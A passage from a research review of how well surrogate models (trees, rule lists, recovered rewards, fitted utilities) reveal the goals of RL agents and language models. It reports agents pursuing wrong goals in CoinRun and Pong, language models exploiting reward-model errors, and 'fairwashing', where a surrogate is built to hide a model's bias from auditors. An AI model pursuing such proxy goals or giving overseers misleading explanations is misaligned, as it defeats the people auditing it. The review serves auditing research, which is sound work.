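Surrogates with lower value errors generally earned higher returns in cart pole, but not in mountain car or Flappy Bird. In mountain car, the M5 tree with linear formulas had the lowest value error but a worse return than the U-tree, whose error was more than twice as high. Kendall's τ between the surrogates' rankings by value accuracy and by return is 0.73 in cart pole and −0.07 in mountain car, with six surrogates in each game, and 0 in Flappy Bird, with four.

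The training data explains part of the mismatch. The researchers recorded the agent throughout its training, so the early data came from poor play, although the value estimates came from the finished agent. CART and M5 fitted all the data equally, while the U-tree learned from it in order and ended up fitting the most recent data, from skilled play, more closely. The value errors were averaged over the entire recording, so M5's accuracy in states that a skilled player rarely visits improved its score.

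The comparison therefore mainly confirms that a score depends on the choice of test states, and it does not cleanly compare matching values with matching actions. Liu and colleagues did not measure action agreement. Their value errors do not directly compare the actions within a state either, because each recorded step includes only the value of the action that the agent took. A tree could have a low error on those steps and still give inaccurate values for the other actions.

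A second experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers trained the U-tree on play by the finished agent instead, the tree's average value error and return both rose in all three games. In Flappy Bird, the error rose from 0.019 to 0.024 and the return from 97.62 to 103.32. These changes are small, and the two sets of errors come from different test data.

In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard later tested U-trees on pairs of agents. The two agents in each pair reached similar returns, but one tolerated more random noise in its action values before its performance dropped. The researchers trained four versions of the U-tree for each agent, with different rules for removing unnecessary branches.

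In mountain car, the U-trees that copied the less robust agent had median value errors between 131 and 158 and did no better than random play. The U-trees that copied the more robust agent had errors between 462 and 497, yet scored between −153 and −156, close to their agent's −141. The two agents' values may be on different scales, which would make these errors hard to compare. All returns in this task lie between −200 and 0, so errors above 460 mean that the agent, its U-tree or both gave estimates far outside the possible range. A surrogate with such errors could still choose correctly if its estimates for all the actions in a state were off by about the same amount.

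Comparisons between copies of the same agent avoid this problem. For the less robust Acrobot agent, the four U-trees had almost identical errors, between 25.3 and 25.9, but their returns ranged from −306 to −397, and the tree with the lowest error had the worst return. In cart pole, removing branches reduced the error for the less robust agent from 3.30 to as little as 1.13, but the return stayed at or below that of random play.

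Green and Sheppard conclude that a surrogate's return depends partly on the agent's robustness. They suggest that an imperfect U-tree drifts into states where the less robust agent had not learned to act well, so even copying the agent accurately there would not help. If so, a low return may reflect a weakness in the agent as well as a fault in the surrogate.

### Action agreement and return in the same surrogates

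Dahlin and colleagues also measured action agreement. In mountain car, they tested ordinary decision trees and "soft" trees, in which each branch has a probability, at depths from 2 to 9. The ordinary trees' action agreement rose steadily with depth, and from depth 7 they matched or slightly exceeded the agent's return. The soft trees' agreement peaked at depth 5, where their return also came close to the agent's. The researchers' other measure of fidelity, the difference in return from each starting state, hardly changed with depth.

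They concluded that action agreement predicted performance better in this task. The measure based on returns was worse at predicting the average return, likely because it covered starting states from all over the valley, while normal episodes start with the car at rest near the bottom. A tree can do well from there and badly from most of the other starting states.

In cart pole, the researchers found no clear pattern. Almost all the ordinary trees reached the maximum return of 200, so there was little variation in return for any measure to predict. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that many of the states they tested rarely occur in play, which would weaken the link between either measure and the return.

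They also distilled agents that drive a racing car from screen images. On a single track, trees with at least 16 levels matched nearly all the agent's actions and earned the same return. Kernel machines, another type of surrogate, were useless as drivers when their agreement with the agent was about 60% or lower. The near-perfect scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers split the recorded images at random, and a test image may be almost identical to a training image from the same lap.

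No single level of agreement is enough for every task. A surrogate with 60% agreement was useless on the race track, while Qian and Zhao's tree for RoadRunner outscored its agent with even lower agreement.

### One tree for actions, values and movement

*TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) builds a single surrogate, a decision tree whose leaves each predict the agent's action, the state value and how the state will change next. The values come from the rewards observed after each state, not from the agent's own estimates. Three weights determine how much each kind of prediction counts when the algorithm chooses the next split.

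The researchers first tested it on a simulated vehicle that accelerates left or right along a road with a wall at each end. They used four different rewards and trees with up to 200 leaves. The tree built only to predict actions always predicted them best, and the same was true for values and changes in state. A large tree that gave all three equal weight predicted actions and changes in state almost as well as the specialised trees, but was noticeably worse at predicting values.

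Bewley and Lawry explain that the value often varied a lot within regions where the vehicle's action stayed the same. A tree that predicts values has to divide such a region, which a tree that predicts actions can leave whole. This supports the explanation for why small value trees failed in Li and colleagues' experiments. Someone who wants a short tree therefore has to decide which kind of match matters most.

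They then applied the method to LunarLander, a symmetrical task in which an agent fires engines to land a simulated spacecraft between two flags. They used the highest-scoring agent from a public collection. From 100,000 recorded steps, they built a tree with 450 leaves and used it to draw maps of the agent's actions, values and movement.

The maps showed that the agent landed better from the left, where states had higher values and the approach was more direct. From the right, the spacecraft took a wider path and occasionally missed the landing zone, and then had to shuffle sideways along the ground. The agent also corrected a tilt to one side smoothly but tended to overshoot when correcting a tilt to the other.

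The agent's high average score did not reveal this, and the actions alone indicated it only weakly. The map of the side engines showed that they tended to fire to the left in a band at a certain height, which Bewley and Lawry suggest may explain the wide approach. The values showed where the agent lost reward, and the predicted movements showed how. Some of this evidence comes from paths the researchers simulated with the tree, so it would be worth confirming by running the agent itself from mirrored starting positions.

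The asymmetry is a flaw in the agent's skill and doesn't imply a wrong goal. An agent that pursued exactly the intended reward but had learned to fly better from one side would produce the same maps.

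## Tests on agents known to pursue the wrong goal

The lopsided landings in LunarLander were a flaw in the agent's skill. To test whether a surrogate can expose a wrong goal, researchers need agents whose wrong goal they already know. They can produce one by training an agent in a game where the intended goal always coincides with a simpler cue, then changing the game so that the two no longer coincide.

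### The moved coin

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a route, but the coin was always beside the wall at the right end.

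The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. An agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it by accident, so they also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The trained agents missed it less often than that, so it may still have attracted them slightly. When the coin was in a random place in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often.

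An agent that earns a low reward may have the wrong goal, or it may simply be lost. To tell these cases apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path. Either it is heading for a particular square, or it is following fixed reflexes, such as turning left whenever it faces a wall. They tried this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led straight to where the goal used to be, the method gave a 99.99% probability that the agent was pursuing a goal. For paths that wandered at random until they met a familiar route, the probability was 6.7%. The calculation is impractical in large environments, so for CoinRun they changed the levels and watched what the agent did.

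### The actor and the critic learned different things

The actor and the critic in these agents share the layers that process the image, but they learned different goals. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

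The agent reached the passable wall 114 times and never stopped where the critic's estimate was highest. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value touching the wall. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because the actor learns from the critic's estimates, and each had picked up a cue that worked only in training.

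Langosco and colleagues did not build surrogates of this agent, but their results suggest what perfect copies of its actor and critic would predict. Because the critic estimates only state values, the table shows what it would predict to someone who knows where each move leads and expects the agent to head for the highest-value state.

| Level | Prediction from a copy of the actor | Prediction from a copy of the critic |
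|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the end wall, as in training | Runs right to the wall | Runs right to the wall |
| Coin somewhere else | Runs past the coin to the wall | Runs past the coin to the wall |
| Passable end wall | Runs through the wall | Stops at the wall |

The copy of the actor always predicts the agent's moves correctly. On the training levels, neither copy would reveal a problem, because an agent pursuing the coin, the wall or the far right makes the same moves. When the coin is somewhere else, both copies would show that the agent is not pursuing it. An auditor using the critic's values could therefore detect the failure but would misidentify the agent's goal.

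The copy of the critic is useful here only because the critic had also failed to learn about the coin. If the critic had valued the coin, its copy would have hidden the failure. This case favours matching actions over matching values for predicting what an agent will do in a new situation, although it covers only one agent in one game.

Real surrogates would be less reliable than perfect copies. Suppose a researcher fits three decision trees to the agent's moves on the training levels. One tree predicts moves toward the coin, another predicts moves toward the wall, and the third always predicts a move to the right. All three make the same predictions on those levels and get the same fidelity score, but an auditor who relied on the first would wrongly conclude that the agent is pursuing the coin.

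### Cues that move together

Pong has the same problem, because the height of the opponent's paddle is almost interchangeable with the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues recorded both heights while a player moved at random, and found a Kendall's τ of 0.964. So if we pick two moments at random, the ball is higher at one and the paddle higher at the other in only about 1.8% of cases.

Suppose a tree that follows the opponent and a tree that follows the ball copy the agent equally well whenever the two cues call for the same move. Their scores then differ by

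difference in action agreement = p × (a₁ − a₂)

where p is the share of test states in which the cues call for different moves, and a₁ and a₂ are the two trees' action agreement in those states. If the cues never conflict, p is 0 and the trees tie, however many states the researchers test. If the cues conflict in 2% of states and the agent always follows the opponent, the correct tree leads by only two percentage points. A small difference in how well the trees copy the agent elsewhere could cancel that lead. If the researchers test only states where the cues conflict, the correct tree scores 100% and the other scores 0%.

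Switching to another measure does not help distinguish two surrogates that give the same values in every test state. They get the same value error and ranking agreement, even if one calculates those values from the ball and the other from the opponent.

Researchers therefore have to create states in which the cues conflict. Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, but the screen then looks unlike anything the agent saw in training, and the agent might fail for that reason alone. In a second version of the game, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This is a cleaner test because all the usual objects are present and only the link between the opponent and the ball is broken.

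Langosco and colleagues separated colour from shape in a similar way. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the 102 trials where it could reach the gem without crossing the line. On the training mazes, a surrogate tree that looks for yellow things would have scored equally well as one that looks for lines.

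Changing only the quantities of objects in a game can reveal the wrong goal. In another of their games, the agent needs keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

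*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels that separate the intended goal from the suspected wrong one "distinguishing" levels. It also scores agents by the suspected wrong goal. In one game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, and the suspected wrong goal is to reach a corner. The researchers gave a point for reaching the corner and used this score only for testing. The results suggest that agents that failed to find the cheese could still reach the corner, which points to a wrong goal rather than a lack of skill.

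All these tests required someone to suspect a particular cue. A readable surrogate can help people identify such a cue, as the Pong tree did with the opponent's paddle.

### Repairing the agent or the tree

After finding the problem, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. In the standard game, the new agents averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for agents that could see the opponent and 16.4 for conventional deep networks. Scores in the standard game were therefore almost useless for telling the agents apart. Unlike the others, the new agents could still play when the opponent was invisible. They won points by returning the ball at steep angles, which made it hard for the opponent to reach.

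In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) corrected a surrogate without retraining. They distilled agents into decision trees and converted the trees into short Python programs. One of the six conditions in their Pong program used the opponent's height. After they replaced the opponent's height with the ball's, the program played the standard game about as well as before, and it kept its score when the opponent stopped moving after each return.

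The researchers made a similar edit in Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine. The manual tells players to rescue divers, but the game rewards the agent for killing enemies, not for each diver it collects. The original program brought at least one diver to the surface in 18.6% of cases. After they added a line to it that sends the submarine up once it has collected a diver, the figure rose to 98.5%.

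Such edits make the program a better player but leave the network it came from as faulty as before. The Seaquest edit also corrects a fault in the reward that an auditor could miss even with a perfect copy of the agent's values.

An agent can also score well while pursuing the wrong goal. In Kangaroo, the reward favours punching monkeys over rescuing the joey. Delfosse and colleagues' original agents averaged 2,777 points, close to the human score of 3,035, but did not complete the level. When the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, the agents completed the level every time.

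Kohler and colleagues also tested VIPER's use of action values to weight training states. On the original Atari version of Pong, trees of the same size scored about the same on average with and without this weighting. Bastani and colleagues had found a large advantage on their own version of the game, so the weighting is less reliably useful than their result suggested. Kohler and colleagues suggest the difference may come from inaccurate action values, the more flexible questions in their trees, or how they limited the trees' size.

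### Reading a learned reward

In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) looked for wrong goals in the reward function before any agent had trained on it. Developers often learn a reward function by asking people to pick the better of two recordings of an agent's behavior, then fitting a function that gives the better recording a higher total reward. This function is usually a neural network, but Kalra and Brown used a decision tree that people can read.

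In cart pole, a program took the person's place and preferred recordings in which the pole stayed within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stayed within 2.4 units of the centre. The recordings came from random play, in which the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the 2.4-unit limit. As a result, the tree learned to reward an upright pole but had no clear rule about the cart's position.

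The table shows how agents trained on different rewards performed under the true reward, which has a maximum of 200. The researchers either took the tree's reward from its most probable leaf, which is easier to trace, or averaged the rewards of all its leaves.

| Reward used in training | Start near the centre | Start near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, most probable leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, average of leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
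| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment", because an agent trained on the faulty reward performs well under ordinary conditions. The neural network had the same fault, but they could find it only by training an agent and testing it near the edge. With the tree, they could see that the rule was missing before training one. They also knew what to look for, since they had written the true reward.

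The results were mixed in two Atari games, where the trees work directly from screen images. The researchers interpreted each branch by looking at the screens it sorted most confidently to either side. In Breakout, the tree appeared to reward screens with missing bricks rather than the moment when the ball hits a brick. In Beam Rider, the tree gave no reward for the yellow flash that appears when the player destroys an enemy ship. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently did not distinguish the two events.

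Agents trained on the Beam Rider tree moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without ever firing. So did agents trained on a neural network's reward, but the researchers could not have predicted this by reading the network. However, agents trained on the network scored higher in both games. In Breakout, they averaged 48.9 over the middle half of the results, compared with 29.3 for agents trained on the best version of the tree.

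Agents train directly on these reward trees, so the trees are not surrogates and have no other reward function to match. Kalra and Brown leave distilling existing reward networks into trees for future work. Even a correct reward tree would not guarantee that an agent had the right goal. CoinRun's reward was correct, but its agents still learned to run past the coin.

### Surrogates that hide faults or add them

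A surrogate can match a model in most test cases and still hide a fault that appears in those same cases. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed how a company could exploit this to make a biased model look fair. They studied classifiers, not agents, and measured fidelity as the share of matching answers.

One of their models used US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its unfairness, measured as the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn more than that, was 0.13. Their algorithm searched for short lists of rules that copied the model's answers but were less unfair. Among the lists with at most half the model's unfairness, the one that copied the model best had a fidelity of 90.8% and an unfairness of 0.058. A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important input to the model but the least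 important to that list.

High fidelity offers little protection against a surrogate that understates a model's disparity between groups. Suppose a model gives a favourable answer to 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, a difference of 13 percentage points. A surrogate gives the same answers, except that it switches 36 of those men to unfavourable and 36 of the refused women to favourable. It therefore favours 264 men and 206 women, which reduces the difference to 5.8 points. The surrogate disagrees with the model in only 72 of 2,000 cases, so its fidelity is 96.4%.

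Hiding a bias is not always this easy. For a model that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, the best rule list reduced unfairness from 0.17 to 0.080 but had a fidelity of only 74.8%.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, a follow-up using four datasets, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of detecting such surrogates. One was to check fidelity on people whose data the company had not used to build the surrogate, and the other was to check it after the company had replaced its model. Neither was reliable, because fidelity often remained high. For example, a surrogate that matched a neural network in 95% of cases matched three other types of model in 93% to 95%.

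The follow-up suggests looking at all the surrogates that reach a given fidelity and measuring how much their unfairness varies. If it varies widely, a company can easily choose a surrogate that looks fair. Someone auditing an agent could similarly look for surrogates that match it about equally well but suggest different goals, then test the agent in states where those surrogates predict different actions.

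Knowing the specific case let the researchers establish that the original network did not share this fault. They corrected the tree and found that lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units also solved the problem, but anyone using the network would not have needed the longer paddle. An auditor who finds a suspicious rule in a tree should therefore test the agent itself in the situation the rule describes before blaming the agent.

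### Comparing the measures directly

None of these experiments tests which measure of fidelity is best at exposing a wrong goal. A search of the preprint server arXiv for work from 2025 onwards found no study that does, though a single search could have missed one. Such a study would need agents with known wrong goals, similar agents with the intended goals, and surrogates selected by each measure. Researchers could then check which measure most often selects a surrogate that reveals the wrong goal without raising false alarms about the other agents.

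*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares several kinds of match, but for language models and for other purposes. *DreamTest* (2026) is more relevant because it uses a surrogate to find situations in which an agent fails. The surrogate predicts how episodes would unfold, and researchers then use a real simulator to test the situations that look most likely to cause a failure. They also check whether the surrogate chooses the same actions as the agent, and whether the predicted episodes stay close to the real ones and end at about the right time.

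The surrogate's actions matched the agent's with an R² of 0.82 in a parking task, 0.79 for a simulated humanoid and 0.64 for a car that steers by camera. The imagined episodes were particularly useful for ranking failures in the parking and car tasks, but not in the humanoid task. Closer action matching therefore did not always make the surrogate better at finding failures. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and the failures were not specifically cases of an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

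## Evidence from language models and reward models

Researchers can treat a language model as an agent. Its state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Many studies simplify this by counting a whole answer as one action. Two models then match if they give the same answer, rank candidate answers in the same order, or give each candidate the same score.

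The analogy fails for scores, because a language model usually provides no estimate of future reward. Like many agents, it outputs only probabilities, and some companies withhold even those. Researchers therefore get scores from a reward model (a separate network that rates answers during training), infer a reward from the language model's outputs, or fit utilities to its choices. Direct preference optimisation, a common tuning method, does imply a reward that researchers can calculate from the tuned model's probabilities. But *IR³* (2026) notes that this reward is closely tied to those probabilities and hard to break into parts, so it fits a separate reward network instead.

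### Same answer, different reasons

Someone auditing a commercial language model usually cannot examine its internals. *Surrogate Fidelity* tests whether an open model, whose weights anyone can download, can stand in for a closed one. Researchers can examine the open model's internals, but it is no simpler than the closed model and has not been trained to copy it.

The study compares eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on tasks with a fixed set of answers. For a yes-or-no question, it summarises a model's answer by its log-odds:

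ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

*Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds across all questions. To find out which parts of the input mattered, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much each deletion changed the log-odds. *Attribution fidelity* is the squared correlation between these changes in the two models.

Suppose two models both give "yes" a probability of 80%, so the log-odds ℓ is 1.39 for each. Removing the first sentence lowers one model's probability to 50%, which reduces ℓ by 1.39, but leaves the other's at 80%. Both models give the same answer when the sentence is included, but only the first relies on it.

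The table gives the median over all pairs of models. ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers and use a related statistic, so their figures are not comparable with the others.

| Task | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 0.224 | 0.152 |
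| ANLI (whether a statement follows from a text), three versions | 0.443–0.531 | 0.265–0.308 |
| RACE (reading comprehension with four options) | 0.791 | 0.334 |

Noise does not explain the low attribution fidelity. Resampling the sentence-level attributions on BoolQ gave scores of at least 0.913, while shuffling them gave 0.175.

The two measures differ partly because prediction fidelity pools questions whose answer is "yes" with those whose answer is "no". Two models that usually answer correctly will both have high log-odds on the first group and low log-odds on the second, so their log-odds correlate strongly even if their confidence varies independently within each group. Among BoolQ questions with the answer "yes", prediction fidelity was 0.498 and attribution fidelity 0.428. Among those with the answer "no", the figures were 0.407 and 0.429. Among only the questions that both models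 got right, attribution fidelity was clearly higher, at 0.559 against 0.214 for "yes" and 0.508 against 0.197 for "no". Models that give the same answer do not necessarily have the same reasons, but models do not always agree more on answers than on reasons.

Similar internals did not guarantee that one model could stand in for another either. Attention, which records how strongly a network draws on each part of a text, was similar across the open models, with a median squared correlation of 0.904 on BoolQ. But one model's attention typically explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions.

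A surrogate works better on some questions than on others. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o's answers. In the third of questions where a single sentence supported the answer most strongly, the sentence that most affected Qwen's answer also most affected GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple rule based on shared words and 29% for chance. In the remaining questions, the figure for Qwen was 47%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict when its explanation would also apply to GPT-4o.

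The study does not cover open-ended writing, which is most of what people use language models for. It also leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 models, whose probabilities are not available. Deleting a sentence can show which cue a model relies on, but not its goal. The same is true of making the opponent invisible in Pong.

### Recovering the reward behind a tuned model

Developers often tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the models to write answers that score highly on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to infer a tuned model's reward from its outputs.

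The researchers tuned two models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The models were tiny by current standards, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The researchers then paired non-toxic outputs from each tuned model with toxic outputs from its original version. They fitted a linear score to the original model's internal representation of the texts, so that the non-toxic text in each pair would score higher.

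The recovered reward for the smaller model classified 84.2% of the test sentences correctly, and the one for the larger model 88.5%. Half of the sentences were toxic. Joselowitz and colleagues report that both recovered rewards were more accurate than the original reward. The higher accuracy is useful in a toxicity filter but makes the recovered rewards worse copies of the original, the same conflict that Zhou described for extracted rules.

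In a simpler demonstration with 500 short sentences, the researchers also compared how the recovered and original rewards ranked the sentences. The recovered reward identified 90% of the target sentences, but Kendall's τ was only 0.40. The original reward probably gave these sentences only two scores, in which case ties alone would limit τ to about 0.71.

Recovered rewards that classified about equally well still differed in how heavily they penalized toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues kept the reward from each of 60 rounds of fitting. For the smaller model, they compared eight with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.80. Some of these gave toxic sentences large negative scores, while others mainly gave non-toxic sentences large positive ones. Independent attempts might differ more, since all 60 rewards came from successive rounds of the same procedure. The researchers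 see this variety as a strength because developers can pick the reward that suits their purpose, but it is a weakness for an auditor who wants to know which reward shaped the model.

A more demanding test is to train a new model on the recovered reward. For the smaller model, this reduced the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the original reward. For the larger model, the original reward reduced it only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so the recovered reward's similar result, 22.3%, is weak evidence.

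Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimated a probability distribution over possible rewards, so an auditor can see how uncertain the answer is. Fitting the distribution in five rounds, each starting from the previous result, narrowed it much more than fitting it in a single round, with similar accuracy. In tests on models tuned to be helpful, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the recovered reward scored the tuned model's answer higher than the original model's in about 73% of pairs.

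The remaining uncertainty mattered when Bou and colleagues trained new models. A model trained with the first-round reward learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic and breaking off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward did. However, a narrow distribution can still be centred on the wrong reward, because the method assumes that the reward is a linear function of chosen features of the text, and more data will narrow the distribution even if that assumption is false.

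The choice of data also matters. *Learning from Failures* (2025) concentrates on pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or with low confidence, and reports that this shrinks the set of rewards that fit the data. In the toxicity experiments, Joselowitz's group knew the reward in advance and selected pairs that differed in toxicity. Such pairs would reveal little about an unrelated goal the model had learned in training.

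### Reward models with the same ranking

A reward model is itself a surrogate for the preferences of the people who compared the answers. Benchmarks usually measure its ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. If there are no ties, an accuracy of *a* on all pairs corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 2*a* − 1. Neither measure depends on how far apart the scores are.

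Training does not ignore the gaps. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient, the usual training method, in a simplified setting with one prompt and a few possible answers. Each answer y receives a push of

π(y) × [r(y) − r̄]

where π(y) is its current probability, r(y) is its score and r̄ is the average score, weighted by probability. An answer becomes more probable if its push is above the average push, weighted in the same way.

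The table applies this formula to an invented case with two reward models. Both rank the three answers correctly, so both have 100% accuracy.

| Answer | Probability | First model's score | Push | Second model's score | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10% | 1 | 0.072 | 1 | 0.174 |
| Middling | 60% | 0.8 | 0.312 | −0.9 | −0.096 |
| Bad | 30% | −1 | −0.384 | −1 | −0.078 |
| Weighted average | | 0.28 | 0.079 | −0.74 | −0.064 |

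With the first reward model, training initially pushes the best answer up slightly less than average, so that answer becomes less probable while the middling answer quickly becomes more probable. With the second, the best answer becomes more probable and the middling one less. If the first model's scores are the true ones, the second scores the middling answer far too low, but this error makes it the better one to train with.

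Shang and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the altered reward scored the middling answer as low as the bad ones. Training on the true scores stalled at the middling answer for a while, whereas training on the altered scores led directly to the best one. They proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is improbable enough at the start of training.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the gaps between scores also matter for a real language model, with 2.8 billion parameters. They treated the scores of one high-quality reward model as the true reward, then made a version that kept the answers in the same order but shrank the differences between their scores. Training on this version raised the true reward more slowly than training on ordinary reward models, even though those ranked only 59% to 66% of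 pairs of the language model's own answers correctly.

The researchers attribute this to the variance of the scores, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn answers. On a common scale, the variance was 0.111 for the compressed version, 0.256 for the true reward and between 0.314 and 0.630 for the ordinary reward models. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. Six models is a small sample, and the compressed version, which was perfectly accurate but led to slow training, probably accounts for much of the negative correlation.

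Accuracy still matters in longer training, because a language model can learn to exploit a reward model's errors until the true reward falls. It also matters if developers skip this training and instead generate several answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this selection, regardless of the size of the gaps between its scores.

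Comparisons of publicly available reward models also find that accuracy is loosely related to training results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its benchmark roughly identifies the reward models that train language models poorly, but that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained similarly good language models. Results were much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different base models. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models with 13 reward models, and tested a version of ranking accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to harm training. This version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

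One possible reason is that training changes the answers the reward model scores. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a small artificial example in which the reward model ranks the initial policy's outputs accurately but becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Accuracy, like fidelity, therefore depends on the test cases.

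### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. For each model, they gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and adjusted these numbers to fit the choices with the formula

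P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half when the two averages are equal and approaches 1 as x's advantage grows. The resulting surrogate is just a list of numbers that predicts the model's choices and ranks all the outcomes.

Larger models' choices fitted the formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only slightly more than 60% of the time.

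The most widely discussed results depend on the gaps between utilities. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country, and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The logarithm makes such exchange rates sensitive to errors in b. If two countries' curves have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a, so an error equal to a in that difference changes the rate by a factor of about 2.7.

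The ranking is more stable than these rates. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with five models and 50 outcomes, but made the choice part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. Rankings from different contexts had an average rank correlation of 0.96, but on average 60.8% of outcomes still changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

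Exchange rates, which this study defined as ratios of utilities, varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Some outcomes that matter for safety also changed rank. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing an AI's self-modification ranked above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions when the task was a school essay, for two when it was a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

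The shifts may be changes in preference, or a model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what it expects the user to want there. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. Rewording the question has less effect than changing the task. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' decisions in scenarios about values varied by only about 2.5% across five wordings of the prompt.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested consistency differently, by checking whether a model that prefers A to B still does so when A is improved. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison with an alternative if it never chose a better version over that alternative less often than a worse one. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed 25% to 54% of the comparisons when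 they answered immediately, and 58% to 74% when they reasoned first. The largest was not the most consistent in either case. The test is strict because a small dip at any of the six steps between versions counts as a failure, so a 50% pass rate does not mean that half of a model's choices are incoherent.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one set of dollar values can reproduce a model's answers about a person's preferences for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. It concludes that the answers are not consistent in this sense, and notes that consistent answers would not show that the values were right.

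Utilities that predict a model's choices well may not predict its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. A panel of AI judges, which did not see this promise, compared work written for outcomes the model ranked high with work written for outcomes it ranked low. Excluding ties, work for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of comparisons, no better than chance.

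When Zhou and Ackerman added an explicit instruction to make an effort, the work won 76.8% of comparisons with work written without it, so the models were capable of better work and the judges could recognise it. The models also took some account of the promised outcome, because work written for a harmful outcome won only 40.5% of comparisons with work written for no particular outcome. The fitted utilities predicted what the models would choose when asked, but not which outcomes would lead them to do better work.

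## Studies of people who read surrogate explanations

Fidelity scores compare a surrogate with an agent, but an auditor also has to draw the right conclusions from reading the surrogate. Researchers who test explanations on people usually measure whether readers can predict the agent's next action, whether they can identify its priorities, or whether they trust it. An explanation can help with one of these and not the others. For example, someone could predict nearly every move of the Pong agent in ordinary games and still not realise that it follows the opponent's paddle.

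### Predicting the next action

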